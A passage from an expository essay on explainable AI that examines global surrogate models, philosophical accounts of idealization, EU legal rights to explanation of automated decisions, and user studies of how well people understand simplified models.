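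Suppose a second analyst proposes the rule "reject anyone with two or more missed payments", which also matches the bank's model in 850 of the 1,000 cases. Since only two decisions are possible, the two rules contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The number of contradictions can range from zero, if both are wrong about the same 150 people, to 300, if they are wrong about entirely different people. Both rules have a fidelity of 85% however often they contradict each other, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer one. Palar and colleagues report the same problem in engineering, where accurate surrogates of one system can produce entirely conflicting accounts of which features matter.

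Páez infers from this multiplicity that a surrogate's value depends on its users as well as on how closely its structure matches its target. He calls toy surrogates "epistemic tools", a term from the philosophy of science for models valued for what people can do with them. The debt rule is a model of the bank's model because its developer intends it to be, but that doesn't make it a good one. It is good if it lets people use the bank's model successfully or change its decisions.

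By understanding, Páez means *objectual* understanding, which is understanding a whole system, such as a subway network, and how its parts depend on one another. A person who has it can say what would happen if things were different. Páez says that to understand a target model in this way, a person must grasp how its main features affect its output and be able to connect those features to things in the real world.

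This is also why he thinks a global surrogate should come before explanations of single decisions. An applicant might learn that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, but she still wouldn't know whether £42,000 and a smaller debt would also have worked. She could collect many such facts without seeing how they fit together. A rule list or tree gives her an answer for every combination, though the answer is sometimes wrong.

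The analyst can check a surrogate against a "ground truth" by changing a single applicant's debt, rerunning the bank's model and seeing what happens. Páez is therefore mistaken to say that many surrogates can fit because there is no ground truth. Many rules can reach 85% agreement partly because 85% is a low bar. If the analyst required agreement on every possible input, all the remaining surrogates would give identical answers, even if they expressed them differently. So many surrogates fit largely because each is allowed to be wrong some of the time to keep it simple.

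The other difficulty is that usefulness still depends on truth. Páez requires people to draw *correct* conclusions about what would happen if things were different. An applicant who expects approval once her debts fall to 39% of her income is either right or wrong about the bank's model. Páez's standard is therefore more demanding than the phrase "pragmatic understanding" suggests, and average fidelity can't show that a surrogate meets it.

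In Páez's example, patients could learn from the diabetes tree how lower cholesterol and less smoking would affect their classification. The tree passed its developers' small test on questions of this kind. But a patient also wants to lower her actual risk. Páez acknowledges that a surrogate alone can't supply the causal knowledge this requires, and calls the surrogate an initial step.

### When a simplification shifts the blame

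Sullivan agrees that falsehood isn't in itself the problem, but gives an example of an idealization that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the distortion was later removed.

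Suppose a farm and a motorway each deposit the same amount of nitrogen on a nature reserve 6 km away. Because the model cuts off road pollution at 5 km, it attributes all of the nitrogen to the farm. The cut-off was harmful because people used the model to decide who was responsible, and how far road pollution travels affects the answer. The same limit might have been harmless in a model that estimated only pollution right beside roads.

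Sullivan's SIDEs framework (the name stands for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations") checks a simplification in five respects:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, such as understanding a model or helping someone to reverse a decision.
- **Practice:** the method of simplifying, and why it suits that purpose.
- **Ideals:** the values behind the practice, such as keeping only what makes a difference.
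- **Rules:** tests of whether a particular simplification lives up to those ideals.
- **Presentation:** whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

An idealization succeeds only if it is acceptable in every respect and those respects fit together. The nitrogen cut-off went wrong because a method chosen to save computation didn't suit the purpose of assigning responsibility.

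To apply the framework, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods aim at *minimalist* idealization, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest. She finds this kind of idealization in the ideal gas law, and it is much like the Aristotelian kind that Páez describes. She then proposes three rules for testing whether a method achieves it.

Her *map* rule requires the explanation model to give the same output as the target for every input. The debt rule fails this test 150 times on the bank's existing applicants alone. Matching every output still wouldn't be enough, because two models can reach the same output for different reasons. Suppose the debt rule and the bank's model both reject an applicant who has debts at 50% of her income and five missed payments. If the bank's model would have approved her with a clean payment record, her debt wasn't the whole reason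 for its decision.

The *elimination* rule would catch this. It requires the target's decision to stay the same when someone removes any feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The debt rule treats missed payments as irrelevant, but removing them changes the bank's decision. To run this test, an analyst would first have to decide what "removing" a feature means. Leaving the payment record blank, filling in an average and filling in a perfect record could all give different results.

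Her *probability* rule relaxes either of these tests by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold. On the existing applicants, the debt rule would pass a relaxed map test at 80% but not at 90%. Sullivan thinks such a test could suit engineers looking for faults in a model. But someone who has been refused a loan may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

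LIME and SHAP do badly on these tests. In an experiment that Sullivan cites, the best explanation method approached only 85% agreement with its target, and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even 80% may be too low to support a claim about what caused a decision. Other researchers found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanation, and that they could hide the feature that mattered most. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the methods don't reliably satisfy elimination, but she knew of no experiment that tested that rule directly. So the evidence that they fail is stronger for the map rule than for elimination.

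Selecting a counterfactual explanation is a kind of idealization, even though these explanations look safer because they describe what the target model itself would do. A statement such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can be true, but someone has to select it from many true alternatives. A good selection for one purpose can be a bad one for another. If gender had the largest effect on a decision, an explanation of the decision should mention it, but advice on how to get a different decision can't, since the applicant can't act on it. In Sullivan's view, advice that omits gender is legitimate as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason for the decision.

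Advice depends on how the world works as well as on the model. If moving to a better-paid job resets an applicant's time in employment, a counterfactual that changes only her income describes a situation she may be unable to reach. Sullivan cites a survey which found that most methods for generating such advice don't try to represent these causal connections. She considers this omission a failure in advice, though it could be acceptable in an explanation of how the model behaves.

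Sullivan doesn't conclude that people should give up on these methods. One remedy is to use several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible theories of chemical bonds that each capture something the other misses. But this requires a way to weigh the models when they conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so she thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a system.

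Páez could reply that toy surrogates were never minimalist idealizations, so Sullivan's rules for those don't apply. Sullivan's framework allows for other kinds of idealization, but she warns against declaring success just by naming a new one. Whoever proposes one has to justify it and say what would count as failure. Páez partly does this by requiring reasonable fidelity and tests with users. But he doesn't say how much fidelity is reasonable or which questions the users should be able to answer, so it is hard to tell when a toy surrogate has failed.

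### Useful or merely persuasive?

If a surrogate is valuable for what it does for people, a false but reassuring one might seem valuable too. Knoks and Raleigh report that the philosopher Juan Durán compares typical explanation models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accounted for the apparent backward motion of the planets while putting the Earth at the centre. The comparison is awkward for Páez because astronomers used Ptolemy's system successfully for centuries. A company can also deliberately choose an explanation that makes an unfair system look fair.

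Páez replies that understanding is an ability that other people can test. Fleisher likewise separates understanding from the "aha!" feeling that often comes with it. Someone who has only been persuaded will be confident, while someone who understands the bank's model should be able to predict its decisions on applications she hasn't seen. The difference matters because, as Sullivan notes, researchers have found that explanations can manipulate people's trust.

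This is a good reply, but the result depends on the questions in the test. Suppose the bank's model also penalises people from certain postcodes. Applicants who had read the debt rule might do well on a test about the effect of paying off debts without knowing that their address could count against them.

It also matters whose purposes the explanation serves. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* distinguishes an explanation's immediate aim, making some aspect of a model clear, from its ultimate aim, which varies with the setting. He describes a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk, and could not ask how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. Boge suggests that the ultimate aim of explanation in medical practice may be to get patients to consent to the most reliable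 methods, or simply to save lives.

With that aim, being persuasive is part of being useful. An inaccurate explanation could save lives if it led more patients to choose the robot, although consent based on a misleading account is worth less than informed consent. The aim is different in law. Boge discusses a hiring system that rejects a Black woman, possibly because of her race, and says the ultimate aim of an explanation in that case is to establish who is responsible. A persuasive but false explanation would defeat that aim, since it could direct attention away from the actual cause. So a persuasive explanation can be useful in some settings, but persuasiveness is not enough when people need an explanation to challenge a decision.

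### Reporting every surrogate that fits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a proposal that addresses both the choice of questions and the existence of multiple surrogates. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the method made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that people who explain AI systems make similar mistakes, since many of their methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings.

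In one experiment, simple classifiers were trained to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the internal signals of the language model BERT. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random settings. Their success was therefore weak evidence about what BERT had learned. A surrogate's fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline. The bank rejects 300 of its 1,000 applicants, so a "surrogate" that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 70%. The debt rule's 85% is 15 points higher than the fidelity of this rule, which contains no information about the bank's model.

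The paper proposes to treat every explanation as a surrogate that answers a stated set of questions. Whoever produces the explanation must declare which questions it should answer and how much weight each one has, what form the surrogate may take, and how to measure its errors. The error of a surrogate *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = the average, over the questions *q*, of *D*(the target's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

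where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. This resembles the measure of disagreement used to build surrogates, except that the questions can include "what if?" questions as well as decisions on existing records. If exactly one surrogate has the lowest error, the explanation is *identifiable*. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which either of two pathways is enough to produce the output. A loan decision can have the same structure. Suppose a bank's model rejects anyone who has high debt *or* overdue bills, and every applicant so far has had both or neither. Four simple rules then match every decision on record. The table shows what each predicts for a rejected applicant who fixes one problem or both.

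| | Match with past decisions | Clears debt only | Pays bills only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank's model** | – | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |
| Reject for high debt | 100% | Approved | Rejected | Approved |
| Reject for overdue bills | 100% | Rejected | Approved | Approved |
| Reject for either | 100% | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |
| Reject only for both together | 100% | Approved | Approved | Approved |

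All four rules match the past decisions perfectly, so fidelity on those decisions can't show which rule is right. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either, because the two shortest rules tie and both are wrong. An analyst can find the right rule only by testing the bank's model on applicants who have one problem but not the other. In the paper's version, too, the tie disappears once the questions include what happens when someone changes one pathway at a time. Asking fewer questions can never break a tie between surrogates that fit perfectly, so a bank couldn't narrow the test to make its favourite rule the only one that fits.

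Under the proposal, a bank can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, but it must disclose them, so a regulator could notice that none of them concerned postcodes. The paper argues that usefulness alone isn't enough, because a test of usefulness without a baseline or a measure of uncertainty can still produce a spurious finding (a "dead salmon").

Reporting every rule that fits would give a lay person who wanted one simple rule several that conflict. The paper leaves studies of whether people can use an explanation outside its framework, so it doesn't settle how to handle this. One possibility is to give regulators the full set and applicants only what all the rules agree on. In the loan example, all four rules predict approval for an applicant who both clears her debt and pays her bills. She could safely follow that advice without anyone knowing which rule was right,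 but if the bank's model looked only at debt, paying her bills would not have helped her get the loan.

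## How much does each person involved need to understand?

A regulator can work with several conflicting rules, but an applicant wants one piece of advice she can follow. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They define six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Páez applies these roles to the diabetes forest, and the last column of the table gives an assessment of whether the forest's 31-node surrogate tree is enough for each role.

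| Role | In the diabetes system | What they must be able to do | Is the small tree enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator: builds, maintains or owns the system | The forest's developers | Find faults and repair them | No, but it can point to a fault |
| Operator: enters the inputs and receives the outputs | A nurse or doctor with the patient's record | Enter data correctly and notice mistakes | No, they mainly need instructions |
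| Executor: makes decisions using the outputs | The doctor | Judge when to rely on a risk label | Partly |
| Decision subject: lives with the decision | The patient | Question the label, or change it | For a general picture only |
| Data subject: supplied personal data for training | The roughly 405 patients in the training records | Find out what the developers hold, and perhaps have it deleted | No |
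| Examiner: audits or investigates the system | A medical regulator | Establish whether the system is lawful and safe | No, but it is a place to start |

Páez thinks everyone except the data subjects could benefit from the tree. That is probably true, but a person can benefit from a simple model and still be unable to do what her role requires.

The roles depend on what people do, not on their job titles, and one person can have several. Tomsett and colleagues count bank staff who deal with customers as operators, because more senior staff have already decided how the system's output determines the outcome. A doctor who enters a patient's record and then recommends treatment is both operator and executor.

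The patient may be an executor too, since she has the final say on her treatment, though Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about this. Her role affects what she needs to know. As a decision subject, she wants to know how the forest reached its label, so the tree's fidelity matters to her. But if she is deciding whether to take a drug, she needs to know how accurate the forest is for people like her, and the tree contains no information about that.

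### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches the six roles to four questions, which he takes from the vision scientist David Marr:

- **What** output does the system give for each input?
- **Why** does it do so, meaning which pattern in the world does it rely on?
- **How** does it get from the input to the output?
- **Where**, physically, do those steps take place?

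Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than usual. He illustrates this meaning with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. Its labels were correct, which answers the what-question. But the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network was responding to the weather.

According to Zednik, operators ask what the system does, and creators ask mostly how and where. The other four roles ask why. (A data subject may also ask where, if she wants to know which country's laws protect her records.)

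A small tree shows approximately what a model does. For example, the diabetes tree showed that the forest labelled certain older patients with a nail fungus as low-risk, but explaining why required physicians and records from other providers. So most of the people in the table have a question that nobody can answer from the tree alone.

Páez partly allows for this, since he expects people to connect a model's features to the real world through "folk or expert theories". But this casts doubt on his claim that decision subjects gain the most from the tree. A physician has expert theories that a patient usually lacks, so the physician is likely to learn more from the same 15 questions.

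### What each role would need besides the tree

Operators need to know the correct units and formats. In Zednik's example, a bank clerk who enters a date of birth in the wrong order gets a meaningless risk score, and no surrogate would reveal the mistake. A tree can still help operators decide what to double-check. The diabetes tree first splits on whether the patient is over 50, so a mistyped age could put someone in the wrong half of the tree. Zednik makes a similar point about heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output.

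The doctor already has the forest's label, so she needs to know when it is untrustworthy and doesn't need the tree to predict it. Having seen the pattern with nail fungus, she can give less weight to a low-risk label for a patient who has it. But the tree can include at most 15 of the forest's 382 features, and the forest may have similar faults involving the others.

Developers can read a much larger tree than patients can, so the usual reason for keeping a surrogate small hardly applies to them. They also have to change the forest itself, and Páez says surrogates are "clearly inadequate" for working on the algorithm.

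For patients, the main difficulty is the tree's low fidelity: it often disagrees with the forest about who is at high risk. A patient could follow the tree's questions to "low risk" while her doctor saw a high-risk label from the forest. The tree could still give her topics to raise with the doctor, such as cholesterol and smoking, but the doctor would have to check any conclusion about her own case against the forest.

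Data subjects have more limited aims. Tomsett and colleagues expect some to want their data deleted and others to have moral concerns about its use in decisions about strangers. Deleting a record doesn't change a neural network or a random forest until someone retrains it, but a method that compares each new patient with the most similar stored records changes immediately. A surrogate tree doesn't show what difference any one record made, so a data subject needs a plain account of what data the developers hold and what deleting it would do.

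Examiners often have to reconstruct a decision long after it was made. Tomsett and colleagues say that an explanation produced during an investigation should be identical to the one the person originally received. This is hard to guarantee with an extracted tree, because the procedure draws random artificial patients and a second run could produce different questions. The hospital would have to keep the original tree and the version of the forest it imitated. Even then, an examiner couldn't conclude that the forest ignored a feature because it's missing from the tree, as the student-grade trees without gender showed.

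### Choosing complexity by purpose

Páez's rule is that a surrogate should be as complex as its users' aims require. He notes that the philosopher Wendy Parker calls this an *adequacy-for-purpose* view, which judges a model by whether it is good enough for a particular task rather than by how closely it resembles its target overall. Engineers already work this way, and may leave out a variable that they understand and could easily calculate because it would make the model cumbersome without affecting the accuracy they need.

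To apply the rule, an analyst would list the questions a user must answer, decide how many wrong answers are tolerable, and choose the simplest surrogate that stays within that limit. For example, the analyst could choose among the four rule lists from the earlier loan example, assuming that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed.

| Rules | Disagreements with the bank's model, all 1,000 applicants | Disagreements, 50 self-employed applicants |
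|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 (15%) | 22 (44%) |
| 3 | 90 (9%) | 20 (40%) |
| 8 | 60 (6%) | 18 (36%) |
| 20 | 48 (4.8%) | 6 (12%) |

A debt adviser wants to give callers a rough idea of how the bank decides. She can tolerate errors for 10% of applicants, so three rules are enough. An examiner investigating how the bank treats the self-employed can tolerate errors for 15% of them, but he needs all 20 rules.

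The last 12 rules remove only 12 disagreements in 1,000, so they are of little use to the adviser. But all 12 of those disagreements concern the self-employed, for whom the surrogate's error rate falls from 36% to 12%. The surrogate's purpose therefore affects both *L*, which measures disagreement, and λ, the penalty for complexity, in the formula for building it. Adjusting only λ would change the surrogate's length without tailoring it to the examiner's question.

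### When purposes conflict

No single list in this example suits both users, because three rules are too few for the examiner and 20 are too many for most of the adviser's callers. The bank could publish both lists and state the purpose of each, but they would give different predictions for at least 42 applicants (the difference between 90 and 48). A rejected applicant who saw that the short list predicted approval and the long list predicted rejection would reasonably ask which to believe.

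One person can also have conflicting purposes. According to Páez, patients want to know how to lower their risk label and to be able to trust the system's recommendations. A short tree without odd branches might encourage trust, but a patient who saw the branch about nail fungus would be better able to judge how much to trust the forest.

More rules can't settle a conflict between people who want different outcomes. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a loan applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score, while the lender may fear that she will game a system she understands too well. They expect the system's owners to decide how much to reveal to each role, and the owners may withhold details to protect their intellectual property. Páez adds that creators are in the best position to supply everyone else with surrogates. So a bank would choose the explanation's purpose and level of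 detail, subject to a legal minimum, and it has reasons to tell applicants little.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A diabetes label that a doctor treats as one piece of evidence among several would probably not count.

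The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case, whom the Court of Justice of the European Union calls CK, spent years trying to use this right after an operator refused her the €10-a-month phone contract. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit firm to explain its assessment. The firm challenged the order, and in 2019 a federal court found that the firm had infringed the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused, saying the firm had told her enough, although the firm had added nothing since the court's decision. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

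CK also had reason to doubt the little information she had. According to it, her credit standing was very good, but in the profile behind the refusal, she was rated unable to pay €10 a month. The court-appointed expert wanted her to receive the value for each factor and other people's scores for comparison, as well as the formula, so that she could check what the firm told her.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and express their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible. A company can't meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't refuse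 to explain because the calculation is complex.

The Court suggested telling CK how far the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it said only that the Vienna court *could* find this sufficiently transparent and intelligible, so a counterfactual won't necessarily be enough.

The ruling also limits trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers some of the information secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A regulator or court might therefore see the full model while the person receives only a simple account of it.

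### Can a surrogate meet this duty?

Páez suggests that toy surrogates can help companies provide the information the GDPR requires. He cites Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. A general picture of the system suits that stage, because the company hasn't yet made a decision about them. CK's right under Article 15 is worded the same way, but she was asking about a decision that had already gone against her.

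The judgment doesn't mention surrogates, and its wording supports arguments for and against them. One argument against them is that a surrogate is by definition a different procedure from the one the company applied. Another is that the closest thing to a surrogate in the case, a result that the firm gave CK and said came from weighting her data equally, didn't match the profile behind the refusal. The Court held that if the mismatch was real, the firm had to explain how it had obtained the actual profile.

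But the Court also ruled that neither the algorithm nor a full list of the procedure's steps is an adequate explanation, so every lawful explanation of a complex model has to leave something out. It endorsed official guidance that companies should find "simple ways" to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. A surrogate could do this if what it conveyed was true of that decision.

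Average fidelity doesn't establish that. Suppose half of the debt rule's 150 disagreements involve applicants the bank rejected but the rule would have approved. The rule then gives the wrong outcome for 75 of the 300 rejected applicants, the group most likely to ask for an explanation. The bank couldn't plausibly use the rule to explain a refusal that the rule doesn't predict.

For the other 225, the rule gives the right outcome but sometimes the wrong reason, as it might for the earlier applicant with high debts and missed payments. The bank could test this by rerunning its model once with her debts at 40% and once with a clean payment record. If only the clean record led to approval, the bank should tell her about the missed payments instead.

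The bank would also have to list the data it used, because the Court says that people must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that they must understand how the company used those data. The press release isn't binding, but the same requirement seems to follow from the duty to explain the procedure. The debt rule mentions only debt and income, so on its own it would be incomplete even if it matched all the bank's decisions.

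The most plausible reading is therefore that a bank may use a surrogate to draft an explanation, but must check the draft against its actual model for the person concerned. Publishing a rule list without this check would probably not be enough. Each check takes little computation, since the bank only has to rerun its model on a slightly altered application.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in the case, proposed a stricter standard. He said in his Opinion that the person should be able to verify a consistent causal link between the stated method and the result, and that companies should disclose how they weighted their criteria. The debt rule would do badly on this test because it gives all the weight to one ratio. The Court didn't repeat this test in its ruling, so applicants have a right to a readable explanation but no clear right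 to the means of checking it. An applicant can at least apply a simple rule to herself, and if it predicts approval, she knows it can't be the whole explanation for her refusal.

### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR right leaves a gap where a human makes the final decision with a computer's help, which Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" leaves more room for a simplified account than the GDPR ruling does, but they must still be elements of the real decision. The article applies to listed uses, including credit assessment, but generally not to software that is high-risk because it is a medical device. A diabetes patient whose doctor makes the decisions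 may therefore have neither right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, and notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

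It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was delayed along with those rules. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, says the delay proposed by the European Commission covers Chapter III of the Act. The right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so if the final law kept that scope, the article has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that its credit model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. Until then, an applicant whom a computer rejected without human involvement has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

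The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the text of that right. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it amends the AI Act and two other regulations, but not the GDPR. The Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025. In that form, the proposal would reword Article 22, which defines the automated decisions that Article 15(1)(h) covers, so it could change who is entitled to an explanation. It would also let companies refuse access requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might then try to refuse a request from an applicant who wanted an explanation only to improve her chances next time.

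## Do people understand simpler models better?

The Court of Justice requires explanations to be intelligible, and Páez wants user studies to confirm that people can interpret a toy surrogate. Researchers usually test understanding in one of four ways. With the debt rule, they could show readers new applications and ask which ones the rule rejects, or ask what-if questions, such as whether paying off a car loan would change the decision. They could also ask which group of applicants would gain most from debt advice, or ask readers how well they understand the rule.

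These tests can give different results. *Evaluating XAI* compared explanations based on rules with explanations based on past examples. Rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a case, but neither kind of explanation taught them to predict what the system would do.

A reader can also be right about a surrogate and wrong about its target. Suppose a surrogate has fidelity *f*, and a reader applies it correctly in a share *r* of cases. If her slips are unrelated to the surrogate's errors, the share of cases in which she correctly predicts the bank's decision is

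*rf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)

The second term covers the cases in which the reader's mistake cancels out an error in the surrogate. The one-rule list from the loan example has a fidelity of 85%, so a reader who applies it correctly 98% of the time will be right about the bank's decision in 83.6% of cases. The 20-rule list has a fidelity of 95.2%, but she would have to apply it correctly just over 87% of the time to do as well. If she managed only 80%, she would be right in 77% of cases. A shorter, less faithful surrogate can therefore serve her better, but only if she makes enough additional mistakes with the longer one.

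### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a model is the easiest way to test their understanding, but probably the worst. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 crowd workers predictions of heart disease from small decision trees. Local explanations gave only the rule that applied to the patient, while global explanations listed all the tree's rules for high risk and pointed out the one that applied. Participants rated each explanation and marked which facts about the patient they thought the model used.

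| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understandability (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Share of facts marked wrongly | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The ratings hardly vary, but the error rate for the hard global explanation is more than four times the rate for the easy local one. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because participants had to mark every fact in the tree after a global explanation but only those in a single rule after a local one. The scoring doesn't explain why people felt they understood the hard global explanation at least as well as the easy one, even though they made many more mistakes about it.

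Wording caused some of the errors. The hard explanations contained phrases such as "even if not a heavy smoker", and about half the participants or more left out the fact after "even if", although the model had used it. Most participants also preferred global explanations, which Páez would welcome, but this preference didn't make them more accurate.

### Length and other kinds of complexity

Bastani and colleagues tested their 31-node diabetes tree against a rule list that imitated the same forest. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about each model. Some were about how a particular patient would be classified, and one was about which group a programme to help people stop smoking should target. On average, the students did better with the tree, even though it was much larger.

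One question asked which part of the model mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, but with the rule list only 65% did. The rule list is harder to read because each line applies only if none of the lines above it did. Suppose a bank's list begins "reject if debts exceed 40% of income" and continues "otherwise, approve if income exceeds £30,000". Someone who earns £35,000 but has debts above the limit will wrongly expect approval if she reads only the second line. In a tree, she reaches the question about income only after the one about debt.

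The two models in the experiment differed in layout as well as length, and the researchers had to adapt the questions to each, so the experiment doesn't rule out that larger models are harder to understand. In a second comparison, between a 15-node tree for the pole-balancing controller and a set of rules, the difference was not statistically significant. All the students could program, so the general public might find either format harder.

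Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied one kind of complexity at a time. They wrote rules for recommending food or medicine to invented aliens with unfamiliar tastes and illnesses, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 crowd workers and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. The table gives the estimated extra time per correct answer.

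| Addition to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to keep in mind, such as "employed for two years and no overdue bills". Each one added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings.

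People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept such as "stable applicant" once and then used the label than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. A bank that shortened its rules by inventing labels could therefore make them slower to use. The complexity measure *R* in the formula for building a surrogate should probably penalize a new concept more than an extra line.

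None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think the extra difficulty made participants slower instead. A rejected applicant with a free evening might manage a longer list that would be useless to a clerk with a customer waiting.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction question when the topic was medicines, and less than a fifth when it was food. A what-if question requires the reader to work through the rules twice, once for the original facts and once for the altered ones. Applicants who want a different decision have to answer this kind of question.

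Lage and colleagues cite 2011 work by Allahyari and Lavesson, which found that larger models are sometimes easier to understand. They also cite a credit-scoring study in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats. There must be a limit, since nobody would prefer a tree with 5,000 nodes to one with five. But among models small enough to read, the number of rules is a poor guide to how well people will understand them.

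### The whole truth or nothing but the truth?

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways a short explanation can fall short. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. If a bank tells an applicant only that her debts counted against her, the explanation may be sound but it is incomplete. The debt rule is neither fully sound nor complete, because it turns one influence into a fixed cut-off and leaves out missed payments.

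Kulesza and colleagues tested both properties on 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists, and a program chose up to eight songs for them. It used the habits of people with similar tastes to find artists, then picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Participants received explanations on paper and told a researcher after each song why they thought the program had chosen it. Their score was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

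| Explanation of the song choice | Account of the rest of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the actual trees | Full | Three of the four highest scores |
| One-question surrogate | Full | Second-highest average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |
| Single surrogate tree | Partial | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sample of the actual trees | Minimal | Among the lowest scores |

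Completeness helped people most. Those given a full account correctly named 5.5 of the features that the program used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and wrongly named fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). The researchers had expected the full explanation to overwhelm people, and the single surrogate tree with a partial account to be the best compromise.

Soundness alone was less helpful. People who saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail roughly twice as often as the rest. They also looked at the system overview about half as often as people with the one-question surrogate, perhaps because the trees took up their attention.

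These results are mixed for toy surrogates. The single tree imitated the 100 trees in much the same way as the diabetes tree imitates its forest, and its readers did badly. But they also had a less complete account than the two best groups, which may explain their results. The one-question surrogate was even cruder, but its readers understood the system fairly well because they also had the full overview. They didn't trust it, though. One complained about its constant references to loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

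With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change the order. But all 17 people, at some point, assumed the program had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had received a complete list of the features it could use. Applicants who read the debt rule may similarly imagine other reasons for a refusal, and publishing a list of the bank's data will not always stop them.

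### Noticing the model's mistakes

Some readers need to recognize when a model is wrong as well as anticipate what it will predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and the researchers either showed its formula or hid it.

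In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Only the presentation varied, so this is good evidence that simplicity helps people predict what a model will do. Because the formula was the model itself rather than an imitation of it, the experiment measured only the reader's success, *r* in the equation above.

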